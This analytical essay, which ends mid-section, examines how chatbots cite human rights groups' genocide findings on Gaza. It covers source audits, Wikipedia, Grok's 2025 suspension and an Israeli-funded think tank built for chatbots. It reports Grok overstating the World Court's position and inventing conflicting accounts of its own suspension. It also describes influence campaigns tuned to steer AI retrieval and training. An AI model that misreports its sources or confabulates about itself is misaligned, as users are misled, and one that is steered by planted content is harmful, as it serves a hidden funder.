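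FDD says it wants AI companies to rank state-controlled media lower and federal agencies to examine a chatbot's citations before buying it. At the launch of the study, *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a speaker called foreign influence on chatbots "a serious and growing risk to American security". These policy aims give FDD a reason to prefer a broad definition and a large number, though it also published its method, prompts and data.

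We can't tell from this how often chatbots link to human rights groups, because FDD did not code them as a category. But Al Jazeera ranked third, so no human rights group can have received more than 228 citations across the three conflicts. The only NGO page FDD discusses is PNGO Portal, which belongs to a network of Palestinian NGOs. FDD lists it as state-aligned media and describes it as linked to a terrorist group.

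FDD's data are in a public Airtable database, so an outsider could search them for links to Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and B'Tselem, if the tables include every link. The search would still reveal little about genocide determinations, because only three of the 171 prompts mention genocide, one in each version of the Gaza set. All three are about the ICJ case, and no prompt asks whether Israel committed genocide.

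### Why a link is not a measure of weight

FDD repeated part of its study through the developer interface, which lets programmers query a model directly, and found different links. The answers linked to Al Jazeera for 45 percent of the neutral Gaza questions instead of 70 percent, and to Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, twice instead of 14 times. FDD could not explain the gap, but it is a strong reason not to treat developer-interface results, including the Roundtable's, as a record of what ordinary users see.

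The chat products also changed during data collection. OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and in October Claude began to credit some answers to "general knowledge" or "training data" instead of linking to a source. If one of those answers included an NGO finding, there would be no link to count.

A chatbot's answer can also differ from the pages it links to. When asked which parts of Gaza Israel controlled, ChatGPT answered "more than 50%" and linked to an Al Jazeera article with a figure of 70 percent and a PNGO Portal page with a figure of 81 percent. The higher figures include "no-go zones" and areas under displacement orders, which are not the same as territory under military control, though FDD presents the gap as a serious factual divergence. The example still shows that a user who clicks on a link may find stronger claims than the answer made. A similar mismatch could occur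 if a careful answer about genocide linked to an activist's page, or if an alarming answer linked to a cautious report.

FDD attributes Al Jazeera's prominence to the fact that it publishes a great deal, charges nothing and lets AI companies' software retrieve its pages. FDD cites a count by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71 percent of major news sites blocked AI systems from doing so. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion about Kremlin-linked sites in a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They attributed chatbots' occasional links to these sites more to a lack of other information than to a successful plan to flood the web.

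Human rights groups should benefit from the same conditions. They publish their reports online for free and want them widely read, so a chatbot can probably retrieve Amnesty's page more easily than a newspaper's analysis of Amnesty's legal reasoning. Anyone who deliberately writes for chatbots can benefit too, as the Hanover Institute for Public Policy appears to have done with its page about Amnesty. If this is right, NGO pages may be common in answers about Gaza for reasons unrelated to the credibility the model assigns them.

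### Asking chatbots about their own sources

For its article *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source for OpenAI and Google-Powered AI News*, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, simply asked chatbots which sources they relied on. ChatGPT said it had cited Al Jazeera and Reuters "very frequently" over the previous month. Google's Gemini listed B'Tselem among its most reliable sources on the conflict, along with Al Jazeera and the magazines +972 and Mondoweiss.

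This is weak evidence. A chatbot does not normally have a log of its answers to other users, so ChatGPT had no month of citations to count and was probably producing a plausible reply. Schuster and colleagues' experiments with invented facts had already shown that models' stated preferences among sources can differ from how they handle conflicting claims. The Free Beacon's test therefore could not fully support its headline, though FDD's actual count later also found Al Jazeera near the top.

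Gemini's stated reason for leaving out the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), HonestReporting and CAMERA was that their main function is advocacy, yet its answer defended +972 and Mondoweiss as "advocacy journalism" focused on human rights. B'Tselem also does advocacy as well as research. If Gemini really chose sources this way, advocacy would count against one side only. A preference for B'Tselem would need a different reason, possibly its field research in Gaza.

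When the Free Beacon asked whether Israel was committing genocide, ChatGPT answered that there was "serious cause to believe" it was, but noted that no court had ruled. The Free Beacon complained that the only counterarguments in the answer were brief denials from the Israeli government. The criticism is fair if ChatGPT left out Israel's arguments about intent, but the article doesn't reproduce the whole answer.

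### Forum AI's test of news answers

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, describes a much larger test in *Introducing NewsBench*. It put 3,136 prompts about news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 responses. It graded them with AI judges that it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time.

Forum AI reported that 35 percent of answers about foreign policy cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. The share was 51 percent for ChatGPT and 44 percent for Grok. Forum AI's examples are mostly Chinese and Russian outlets, and its account doesn't mention Al Jazeera, so the 35 percent figure is not comparable with FDD's 57 percent. Like FDD, Forum AI published no count for human rights groups.

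One of its examples does concern genocide. In an answer about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. China is the accused party, so the link is sensible if ChatGPT used it for China's denial but a serious problem if ChatGPT used it for the facts. Forum AI does not explain how ChatGPT used it, and counting links would not show this.

Forum AI also found that good sources do not guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41 percent of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 9 percent for ChatGPT. Anthropic told Bloomberg it would welcome a chance to review the data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The Roundtable transcripts fit this result fairly well. Claude named respected organizations more often than the other leading models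 did, but it misreported one of them.

In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), experts rated what eight free chatbots wrote, rather than what they linked to, on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries. On the persecution of LGBTQ+ people in Egypt, several chatbots gave detailed accounts of police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations. On West Papua, where independent information is scarcer, they tended to write about "long-standing tensions" and left out many of the allegations against Indonesian forces. The researchers attributed the difference to decades of human rights documentation on Egypt.

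They didn't trace any answer to a particular report, and none of their topics was Gaza. But their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that human rights groups shape answers well before anyone argues about the word "genocide". A model will have more to write about abuses that the groups have covered heavily, whether or not it names the groups. The worry is that it will have less to write about abuses in places where researchers can't work.

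### Wikipedia as an intermediary

The 556 Wikipedia citations FDD counted may include a good deal of material that came from NGOs. If a chatbot reads a Wikipedia article that summarizes Amnesty's report and links to the article, an audit records Wikipedia as the source, not Amnesty. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have already decided whether to use the report, how much space to give it, and whether to attribute its conclusion or state it as fact.

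Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of their judgments about frequently disputed sources. They treat Amnesty as generally reliable for facts and NGO Monitor, the human rights groups' most persistent critic, as unreliable for facts. In June 2024 they also judged the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The ratings are meant to measure accuracy rather than neutrality, which is the right distinction for judging advocacy organizations like these, though outsiders may doubt that the editors apply it evenly. A chatbot that relies on Wikipedia adopts these ratings without telling the user.

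FDD calls Wikipedia's dominance a problem and cites an ADL investigation alleging that at least 30 editors worked together to slant coverage of the conflict. The ADL is a party to this dispute, but its allegation should be judged on the evidence, as Amnesty's findings should be.

The argument is sharpest over Wikipedia's main article on the accusation, which editors retitled in July 2024 from a title beginning "Allegations of genocide" to "Gaza genocide". By the autumn of 2025, the article's opening stated the genocide as fact and listed human rights groups, UN bodies and scholars among those who recognized it. That November, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly objected that the claim was highly contested and that a neutral opening would attribute it to the bodies that made it and mention those that reject it. Many editors replied that Wikipedia's rules require them to follow the best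 scholarship and not to balance it against governments' denials.

Wikipedia should not treat an accused government's denial as equal to a long investigation, since that would be false balance. But the legal question is still open, and attribution would let the article report the strength of expert opinion without implying that the question is settled.

Wikipedia's editors had not settled on Wales's approach across the site by March 2026. In a copy from that month, a related article, *Academic and legal responses to the Gaza genocide*, opens by stating that many experts have assessed Israel's conduct "in the Gaza genocide". This wording presupposes the answer to the question the experts were assessing. A chatbot that copied it would not indicate who had concluded that the conduct was genocide.

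A chatbot's answer can depend as much on which Wikipedia article it retrieves as on how the editors wrote that article. In *Is Israel genociding in gaza*, Sonar Pro cited Wikipedia as a neutral source that described a war and a peace process "without genocide findings". It had presumably retrieved an article about the ceasefire. Wikipedia also has an article called "Gaza genocide", so a slightly different search could have led Sonar Pro to describe Wikipedia in the opposite way.

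### Grokipedia's version

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, in 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its article on genocide in Gaza has "allegations" in the title, a word that Wikipedia's editors dropped from theirs. According to glia.ca's *Grokking the Gaza Genocide* (2026), the Grokipedia article treats the Washington Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Israel, as neutral and dismisses Amnesty and Human Rights Watch as biased.

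That description needs caution because Grok wrote it at a user's prompting. The user had first asked Claude for two documents, one setting out the evidence for genocide and the other rebutting Grokipedia point by point, and then gave both to Grok. Grok agreed with them, called the Grokipedia article unreliable and accepted that Israel was committing genocide. The Grok models on the Roundtable never accepted that conclusion, even after reading other models' arguments. Supplying only one side's documents can apparently change Grok's answer, but the change doesn't show which answer is right.

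If the description of Grokipedia is accurate, a chatbot could retrieve a Wikipedia article that cites the Amnesty report as support for an established fact, or a Grokipedia article that describes the same report as the work of a biased group. It can avoid both versions by retrieving the report itself and attributing the conclusion to Amnesty.

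## Two incidents: Grok's suspension and the Hanover Institute

In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended its own chatbot, Grok, which then told users it had been suspended for its posts about genocide in Gaza. A year later, journalists found that a website presented as an American think tank was publishing Israeli-funded reports in a format suited to chatbots. No court has ruled on whether Israel committed genocide. Grok implied that one had, while the website repeats in many of its reports that none has.

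The two incidents are examples of how an AI answer about a human rights group's finding can go wrong, either because a chatbot overstates its sources or because a government pays for new ones. Two cases are too few to show how much weight models usually give such findings.

### What Grok claimed

Elon Musk owns X and xAI, the company that built Grok. On Monday 11 August 2025, X replaced Grok's account with a standard notice that the account had broken the platform's rules. When the account returned, Grok told users it had been suspended after stating that "Israel and the US are committing genocide in Gaza". According to Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025), Grok cited the International Court of Justice, UN experts, Amnesty International and B'Tselem, and alleged "US complicity via arms support". The posts have disappeared, so much of what outsiders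 know about them comes from Grok's later description.

| Body cited | Its position on 11 August 2025 | Support for Grok's claim |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Had ordered interim measures and made no finding on genocide | None |
| United Nations | Individual experts had alleged genocide; the commission of inquiry did not report until September | Partial, if the answer names the experts |
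| Amnesty International | Had found genocide by Israel in December 2024 | Yes for Israel, no for the United States |
| B'Tselem | Had found genocide by Israel on 28 July 2025 | Yes for Israel, no for the United States |

The mistake about the Court is the most serious, because only the Court's ruling would bind Israel. None of the four bodies had found that the United States was committing genocide. Amnesty had warned that countries arming Israel risked becoming complicit, but that was not a finding, and the Genocide Convention lists complicity separately from genocide. In the Bosnian case, the Court held that an accomplice must at least know of the perpetrator's intent to destroy the group. Grok's phrase about arms support was therefore closer to its sources than its claim that both countries were committing genocide.

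B'Tselem's report was two weeks old. Developers rarely retrain a model that fast, so Grok had probably found the report, or posts about it, by searching. The search gave it a current and correct finding from B'Tselem, but Grok still misreported the Court.

### Why Grok's account of its suspension is weak evidence

Grok gave users several incompatible explanations for its suspension, citing X's rules on hate speech, a "platform glitch", and users' reports of incorrect answers. It told a reporter that a July update had loosened its filters and made it blunter about Gaza, and it accused Musk and xAI of "censoring me", according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025).

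A chatbot writes such a reply from its training, its developer's instructions and whatever it retrieves. Grok's training ended before the suspension, and there is no sign that it could read X's moderation records. It could read X users' guesses about the suspension and repeat them as fact. Users who asked whether X had censored Grok also suggested an answer in the question. ChatGPT's account to the Washington Free Beacon of which sources it had cited over the past month had the same weakness.

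A chatbot has access to its current instructions, so its claims about them deserve slightly more attention, but someone still has to check them. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The New Arab's *Elon Musk’s X chatbot Grok says Israel is committing genocide* (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin acknowledged the change and blamed a new employee. In May, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. These cases made interference in August easy to believe, but no comparable confirmation followed.

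Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He is probably right about Grok, but his claim of an error comes from the owner of both companies and doesn't say what the error was. The cause remains unknown, and RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), which carries the same AFP report, notes that there was no official explanation.

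After the suspension, Grok answered that the Court had found a "plausible" risk of genocide, that intent was unproven and that war crimes were likely. This answer was more cautious but repeated the common misreading of "plausible". In Arab News' summary, the revised answer no longer mentions Amnesty or B'Tselem and gives no source for the war crimes claim. If the summary is complete, Grok corrected an overstatement about the Court partly by dropping two findings it had reported correctly.

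xAI may have changed Grok's instructions in between. But chatbots also give different answers to the same question, and nobody published repeated tests from before and after the suspension. The Grok models that later voted no in all 14 forced votes on the AI Roundtable were newer versions, so those votes can't settle it either.

### Who paid for the Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing on 6 August 2026. Its contracts are unusually easy to trace because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires firms that do publicity work for foreign governments to register, disclose their agreements and file copies of what they distribute.

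Piro, a New York media company, registered on 2 June. It listed its client on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) as the German arm of the advertising group Havas, acting for the Israel Government Advertising Agency, known as LaPam. The attached work order, dated 30 April, is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", and its largest item is $400,000 for video production. The order does not mention a think tank or research reports.

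The Jerusalem Post found a second order in a later filing. The order adds $100,000, paid in two monthly instalments, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. The newspaper dates the order 20 July, while 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* gives 20 June. The July date fits better because Piro filed the order on 29 July.

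Press figures differ mainly because reporters counted different orders. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Midlane, 2026) describes a $100,000 campaign. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* reports that Piro "has received" $900,000, but the order gives only the value of the work. Piro declared in its *Registration Statement* (2026) that it had not yet received any money.

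The smaller order probably paid for Hanover. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* says that, according to the documents, more than a dozen of the institute's articles were part of a $100,000 campaign. The filings don't rule out money from the larger order as well. Piro disclosed contracts worth $1 million, but nobody has shown how much of that money went to Hanover.

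The filings also don't say that the purpose is to influence AI. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the company's job was to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record". But Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and the site has a file that helps language models read it. +972 Magazine's *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026) reports that Piro built the site with Res, a service that studies what chatbots cite and helps clients write pages to match. Nearly all the headlines are questions a user might type. Together, these details strongly suggest that the site is meant for chatbots and the people who use them.

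According to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), the Guardian found no legal entity, address or named researcher behind the institute. But the funding was partly disclosed. The copy of the Amnesty report that Piro filed on 11 August has a notice at the bottom naming Piro, Havas and LaPam. The institute has also said that, because of its funding, it does not call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral", although +972 Magazine reports that it originally claimed to have no external funding. A careful human reader could find the notice, but a chatbot might miss it if it retrieved only a passage from the middle of the page.

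### The Clock Tower X contract

Clock Tower X, owned by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, has a much larger contract, also through Havas. Clock Tower X (2026) disclosed seven monthly sums of $4.5 million from April to October 2026, $31.5 million in total, for a campaign in the United States "to combat anti-Semitism". Responsible Statecraft gives the contract's value as $46.5 million. That figure probably includes earlier orders, since Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Israel had already paid Parscale's firm $9 million by April.

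The work included nine websites meant for chatbots to find. The team built an imitation AI platform to see which pages it would pick up, and found that well-sourced, factual and tightly organized text did best. The filing describes the $31.5 million as "digital advertising", and the firm also ran a text-message campaign, so the sum can't all be counted as money spent on influencing AI.

### The report on Amnesty's genocide finding

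Hanover published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August. It released 73 of them in two days, which would be a remarkable pace for human researchers. The AI-detection tool Pangram classified three articles as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies, and another tool, GPTZero, flagged all 12 that Responsible Statecraft ran through it. Such tools make mistakes, but the pace of publication makes these results easy to believe.

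The report on Amnesty, dated 10 August, is mostly accurate. It dates Amnesty's conclusion correctly, gives both parts of the legal definition, and keeps the genocide finding separate from Amnesty's 2022 report on apartheid, which uses a different treaty definition. Its problems are mainly omissions in the short answers under its headings.

| Question on the page | Opening answer | What is missing or wrong |
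|---|---|---|
| Does Amnesty say Israel committed genocide? | "Yes." | Amnesty's conclusion that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference |
| How many incidents did Amnesty examine? | "Fifteen." | The evidence on blocked aid, demolished land and officials' statements |
| Did Amnesty's Israeli section accept the finding? | "No." | The section's view that the killing was horrific and that Israel might have committed serious crimes |
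| Do these framings correlate with antisemitic attitudes? | "Over 55%." | The number answers a different question |

The page's figure of fifteen air strikes is correct. The page describes these strikes as only "part of the basis" for Amnesty's conclusion and mentions interviews and documents, but it omits that Amnesty's case depends heavily on living conditions and on what Israeli leaders said. A reader could reasonably think that Amnesty found genocide on the basis of 15 air strikes.

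The treatment of intent is worse. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy cites the critique in Just Security and sets out the only-reasonable-inference standard, but doesn't say that Amnesty claimed to have met it. It also omits Adil Haque's reply to the critique. Its page makes one error in Amnesty's favor, saying that the critics dispute only intent and not the documentation, when they also challenged how Amnesty used the air strikes as evidence.

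The page's section on courts omits *South Africa v. Israel*, the pending case about this accusation. It instead describes an American lawsuit that Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California, dismissed in January 2024, almost a year before Amnesty's report came out. The page calls the American record "silent on the substance". White had no power to decide the issue, but he wrote in the dismissal order that Israel's conduct might plausibly amount to genocide.

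The page also makes Amnesty's genocide finding seem more isolated than it is. It lists Human Rights Watch and B'Tselem as having made apartheid findings before Amnesty did, but it lists no one else's genocide findings. The writers must have known about the UN commission's genocide finding, because Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), published the same day, mentions it.

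### Labels that treat every source alike

The page labels its sources more carefully than many news stories about Gaza do. It calls Amnesty's conclusion "the organization's own determination" and its casualty figures "the organization's own count". These labels are correct, and the page applies similar ones to Israeli sources. It describes the figure of 13,000 dead fighters as the army's own count, says that no one has independently verified the foreign ministry's aid figures, and calls NGO Monitor an advocacy group.

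Labelling everything the same way, however, hides differences in quality. Amnesty sent its questions to the accused government and published its evidence at length. The food tonnages come from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, and according to the page, suppliers declared them and nobody weighed the goods at the crossings. The label "own count" fits both, but they are not equally easy to check.

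The page then describes published material on both sides as "largely of that type" and says it will rely instead on treaties, court records, official statistics and peer-reviewed research. All the peer-reviewed research it cites is about antisemitism, so a rule that looks like a preference for better evidence changes the subject from what happened in Gaza to what people think about Jews.

### What the antisemitism figures add

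None of the five "Key Findings" at the top of the page comes from Amnesty. Two are Israeli figures on deaths, from the army and a policy institute, and the other three are studies of antisemitism or attitudes towards Israel.

One study examined 1,504 comments on British news outlets' Facebook pages in May 2021 and coded 26.9 percent as antisemitic. The apartheid analogy appeared in 5.2 percent of those, or about 21 comments. All the comments predate both Amnesty reports, so they can't show how either report affected public debate. The page doesn't give the analogy's frequency in comments not coded as antisemitic, so the 5.2 percent can't show whether the analogy is a sign of antisemitism. Wullman reports that Hanover cited this study 454 times across 88 of its reports.

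The "Over 55%" answer is misleading. The figure comes from research in which a statistical model of antisemitism and conspiracy beliefs accounted for over 55 percent of the variance in attitudes towards Israel, that is, of the differences between people's scores. It is not a correlation between accusing Israel of genocide and disliking Jews. The page's conclusion attributes the 55 percent to conspiracy beliefs about Israel alone, which contradicts its earlier description. A chatbot that extracted the heading and the bold number would give a false answer, even though the correct statement is on the same page.

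The page concedes that "none of these studies measures whether a legal characterization is correct". That is true, so it is unclear why the studies take up so much of a report on Amnesty's legal conclusion. People's motives for using the word "genocide" have no bearing on whether Amnesty's evidence is good, though antisemitism is a serious subject and some people surely use the word out of hostility to Jews. Putting the two subjects together will likely lead an answer about Amnesty to warn about antisemitism as well, so that the user starts to doubt the finding without having seen a reason to.

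### When a true caveat informs and when it steers

Wullman reports that, according to the Guardian, 20 of the 124 reports state that no court has issued a final verdict. The same statement would have improved Grok's posts by correcting the false belief, which Grok had spread, that the World Court supported its claim. A reader who asks what Amnesty concluded may also not know that Amnesty's findings aren't legally binding, so it helps to say so once.

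The caveat biases readers when they don't learn why there is no verdict. The Court is not expected to rule on Gaza before 2030, so the lack of a ruling in 2026 reflects its timetable, not the strength of the evidence. The World Court did not find that Myanmar committed genocide until 19 November 2026, nine years after the killings. No court has cleared Israel of genocide either. "The case is pending and the Court has not ruled either way" is just as short and favors neither side.

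Hanover's page on war crimes has the same problem. It opens by saying that "no court has entered a verdict" and counts zero trials and zero convictions. Several paragraphs later, it explains that the International Criminal Court can't try suspects in their absence, and that nobody has arrested Benjamin Netanyahu or Yoav Gallant. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about guilt. The page also claims too broadly that such a case cannot reach the confirmation of charges. The Court's statute allows a confirmation hearing without the suspect in some circumstances, and the judges held one for the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony in 2025.

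In an article on starvation that 404 Media quotes, Hanover also argues that adding a seventh organization does not turn organizations' conclusions into a court's finding. That is true, but Hanover overlooks the possibility that a seventh group has its own witnesses, which would make the underlying claim more likely to be true.

Writers can test a caveat by asking whether they would also add it to a finding they liked. Someone who follows every mention of Amnesty with "no court has ruled" should do the same for Genocide Watch's statement that Hamas committed acts of genocide.

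### Did chatbots use the site?

Reporters ran several small tests in August 2026. The Siasat Daily's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza* describes Politico's testing, and Ynet's Hebrew article *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* describes the Guardian's. The Jerusalem Post and Midlane's outlet, Novara Media, ran their own.

| Tester | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Neutral questions on Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover |
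| The Jerusalem Post | Whether Israel's army is the most moral | Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover; Claude and Gemini did not cite it; Grok used no sources |
| Novara Media | Similar questions | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use Hanover |
| The Guardian | Hanover's own new research | ChatGPT linked to four reports and warned of a controversy over the funding |

The site reached some AI answers within days or weeks, but these tests don't show how often. The Jerusalem Post's question nearly repeated a Hanover headline, which made a match likely. The Guardian's question named the institute, so the site was almost certain to come up in ChatGPT's answer. Midlane attributes Politico's tests to Piro, apparently by mistake. Who ran them matters because a contractor such as Piro has a reason to report success.

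None of the published accounts describes a question about Amnesty's genocide finding. A citation of Hanover's site also doesn't show that the site changed the answer. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same question many times, with and without Hanover's pages in the search results, and compare how the chatbot described Amnesty's evidence.

The results for Clock Tower X are just as mixed. Parscale's team says that popular AI systems have used its sites, but declined to publish data. Axios searched ChatGPT using wording from one of the sites and got no citations to any of them. Microsoft Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained on" the sites' content, according to a Drop Site investigation cited by Responsible Statecraft. That is a strong claim, given how hard it is to tell whether a system was trained on a site's content or retrieved it while answering.

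Training could still matter more in the long run. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, worries that Hanover's text will enter Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training. A chatbot could then repeat the text without citing it, and users could not check where it came from, as Cakirtekin (2026) reports. A few hundred pages are a tiny part of such an archive, but they might have more influence on answers to narrow questions that few other pages address, such as how many incidents Amnesty examined. Piro was still filing new material on 4 September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's register.

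### Why resisting lies is a different test

A more systematic experiment had encouraging results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In mid-July 2026, they asked each of six chatbots with web access a neutral question and a leading question about each story. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

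The chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. Under NPR's fairly strict standard, an answer had to be right at the start, analyse the claim correctly and reach the correct conclusion, and mixed answers counted as failures. By the looser measure of whether the tool challenged the story at all, chatbots did better than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

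This gives some reason to expect that chatbots would reject an outright lie about Gaza, such as a claim that Amnesty had withdrawn its report. It is much weaker evidence about Hanover. Nearly everything on the Amnesty page is true, so a fact-checker would find little to debunk, and NPR did not test selective but accurate text. None of the 15 stories came from Israel or from groups that support the Palestinians.

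NPR's results are relevant to where an answer places its caveats. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI repeated a false story and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, doubts that a warning so far down helps much. An answer that opens with "Amnesty International and the World Court found genocide" and corrects the claim about the Court six paragraphs later would have the same fault.

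Wack's research also found that chatbots make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Many news organizations, UN bodies and NGOs write about Gaza, so reliable sources on the subject as a whole are not scarce. But Hanover's headlines are so specific that few other pages match them closely, presumably by design.

### Efforts in the opposite direction

Several documented efforts push, or could push, chatbots against Israel, though they look different from the Hanover case. In March 2025, X users asked Grok to name, in one word, a country that "deserves to be boycotted for killing children and committing genocide". Grok answered "Israel", and activists shared the reply as if it were a finding. The New Arab got the same answer, and the media scholar Marc Owen Jones told the outlet that Grok was reflecting accusations from respected sources. That may be part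 of the explanation, but the users' question was worded as though some country was guilty, and a one-word answer left no room to say who had concluded it. This made it a poor test, for the same reasons as the forced votes on the Roundtable.

The Anti-Defamation League alleges that Wikipedia editors coordinated to slant coverage of the conflict. If they did, the effect would probably be closer to Hanover's, because chatbots cite Wikipedia so often. The editors would have less control than Piro has, since other volunteers can see and reverse their changes. Qatar's Al Jazeera also appears often in answers on Gaza, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies did not show that the network writes for chatbots.

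Hostile governments also target AI systems. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) warned that chatbots were amplifying falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran had planted. Iran is an enemy of Israel, so its material could well distort answers about Gaza against Israel. The think-tank format is not uniquely Israeli either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to a pro-Russia operation promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as based in Israel. OpenAI said that operation used misattributed academic research, whereas Hanover mostly cites real studies for purposes they don't serve.

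Israel's campaign is the best documented of these partly because Israel hired American firms, which have to register. A government or activist network that writes for chatbots without hiring American firms may leave no public contract. The filings are good evidence of what Israel paid for, but they don't show that its opponents have done less.

Chatbots can treat sponsored material on both sides the same way by naming the funder when they cite it. An answer that uses Hanover should say that the Israeli government pays for it, and one that uses Al Jazeera should mention its funding from Qatar. Amnesty's report is free online, so it is a better source for what Amnesty found than either page. But Amnesty's publications also argue for a position, and an answer based only on them would leave out the strongest objections to Amnesty's finding on intent.

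## Whether citing rights groups makes an answer look one-sided

Perceived slant is how much readers think an AI answer favours one side, whether or not the answer is accurate. Citing Amnesty International on Gaza could increase perceived slant, because many people see Amnesty as a campaigning group. It could also reduce perceived slant, because readers can see whose conclusion they are getting.

No published study appears to have varied the human rights groups cited in an AI answer about genocide and then asked readers how slanted it looked. The closest evidence comes from research on American politics, on citations and on television news.

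### How slanted chatbots look to Americans

The largest study is Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics and showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments of their slant. Respondents, including many Democrats, judged nearly all the models to be left-leaning. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, they saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's models were seen as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the ranking is probably out of date.

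The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, readers found them more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. This instruction would not suit every question about genocide. The ICJ has ruled that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, so a more ambivalent answer about it would be worse, even though it might look more neutral.

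Most of the 30 topics involve trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve. Westwood and colleagues therefore doubt that their respondents were mistaking plain facts for bias. Whether Israel committed genocide is a different kind of question because it combines facts, law and an inference about intent. We can't tell from the study whether readers would accept "Amnesty concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide" as a fact about Amnesty or take it as the chatbot's way of saying yes.

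### Readers who already have a side

Readers committed to one side often see balanced coverage as hostile to them. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students American television reports about the 1982 massacre in Sabra and Shatila, two Palestinian districts of Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought the same reports were biased in its favour.

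If people react to chatbots the same way, no answer about Gaza will look fair to everyone. Complaints from both sides don't prove an answer is balanced, since a careless answer can annoy everybody.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a small experiment with a little more encouraging results. People took part in online discussions with help from a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or gave a balanced account. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. The gap between the balanced and opposing chatbots was more than one standard deviation, which is large. People did not need the chatbot to agree with them to trust it. But a supporter of Israel might well see an accurate list of genocide findings as opposition, however neutral its wording.

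Links to fact-checkers don't necessarily make a chatbot look neutral. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers built left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots that checked news headlines and included at least one fact-checking source where possible. Most users still noticed which way their chatbot leaned. When a random user whose chatbot had opposing politics was compared with one whose chatbot shared their politics, the first was more likely to feel the greater political distance from their chatbot, by 29 percentage points. Because the chatbots were built to lean, this doesn't show that a source can itself make an answer look slanted.

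### Citations raise trust, even bad ones

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

An answer that links to Amnesty's report may gain credibility with readers who never open the link, even if it describes the report incorrectly. A link to Human Rights Watch's report on water could likewise make the false statement that the group made a full finding of genocide more credible. Developers who measured only trust would count this added credibility as a success.

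Ding and colleagues did not vary how partisan the sources were. Five links to human rights groups might reassure a reader who knows little about them but put off one who sees them as campaigners. Trust in these groups probably varies with political leaning, but party predicts it only roughly, because the same person may trust Amnesty on Myanmar and not on Israel.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

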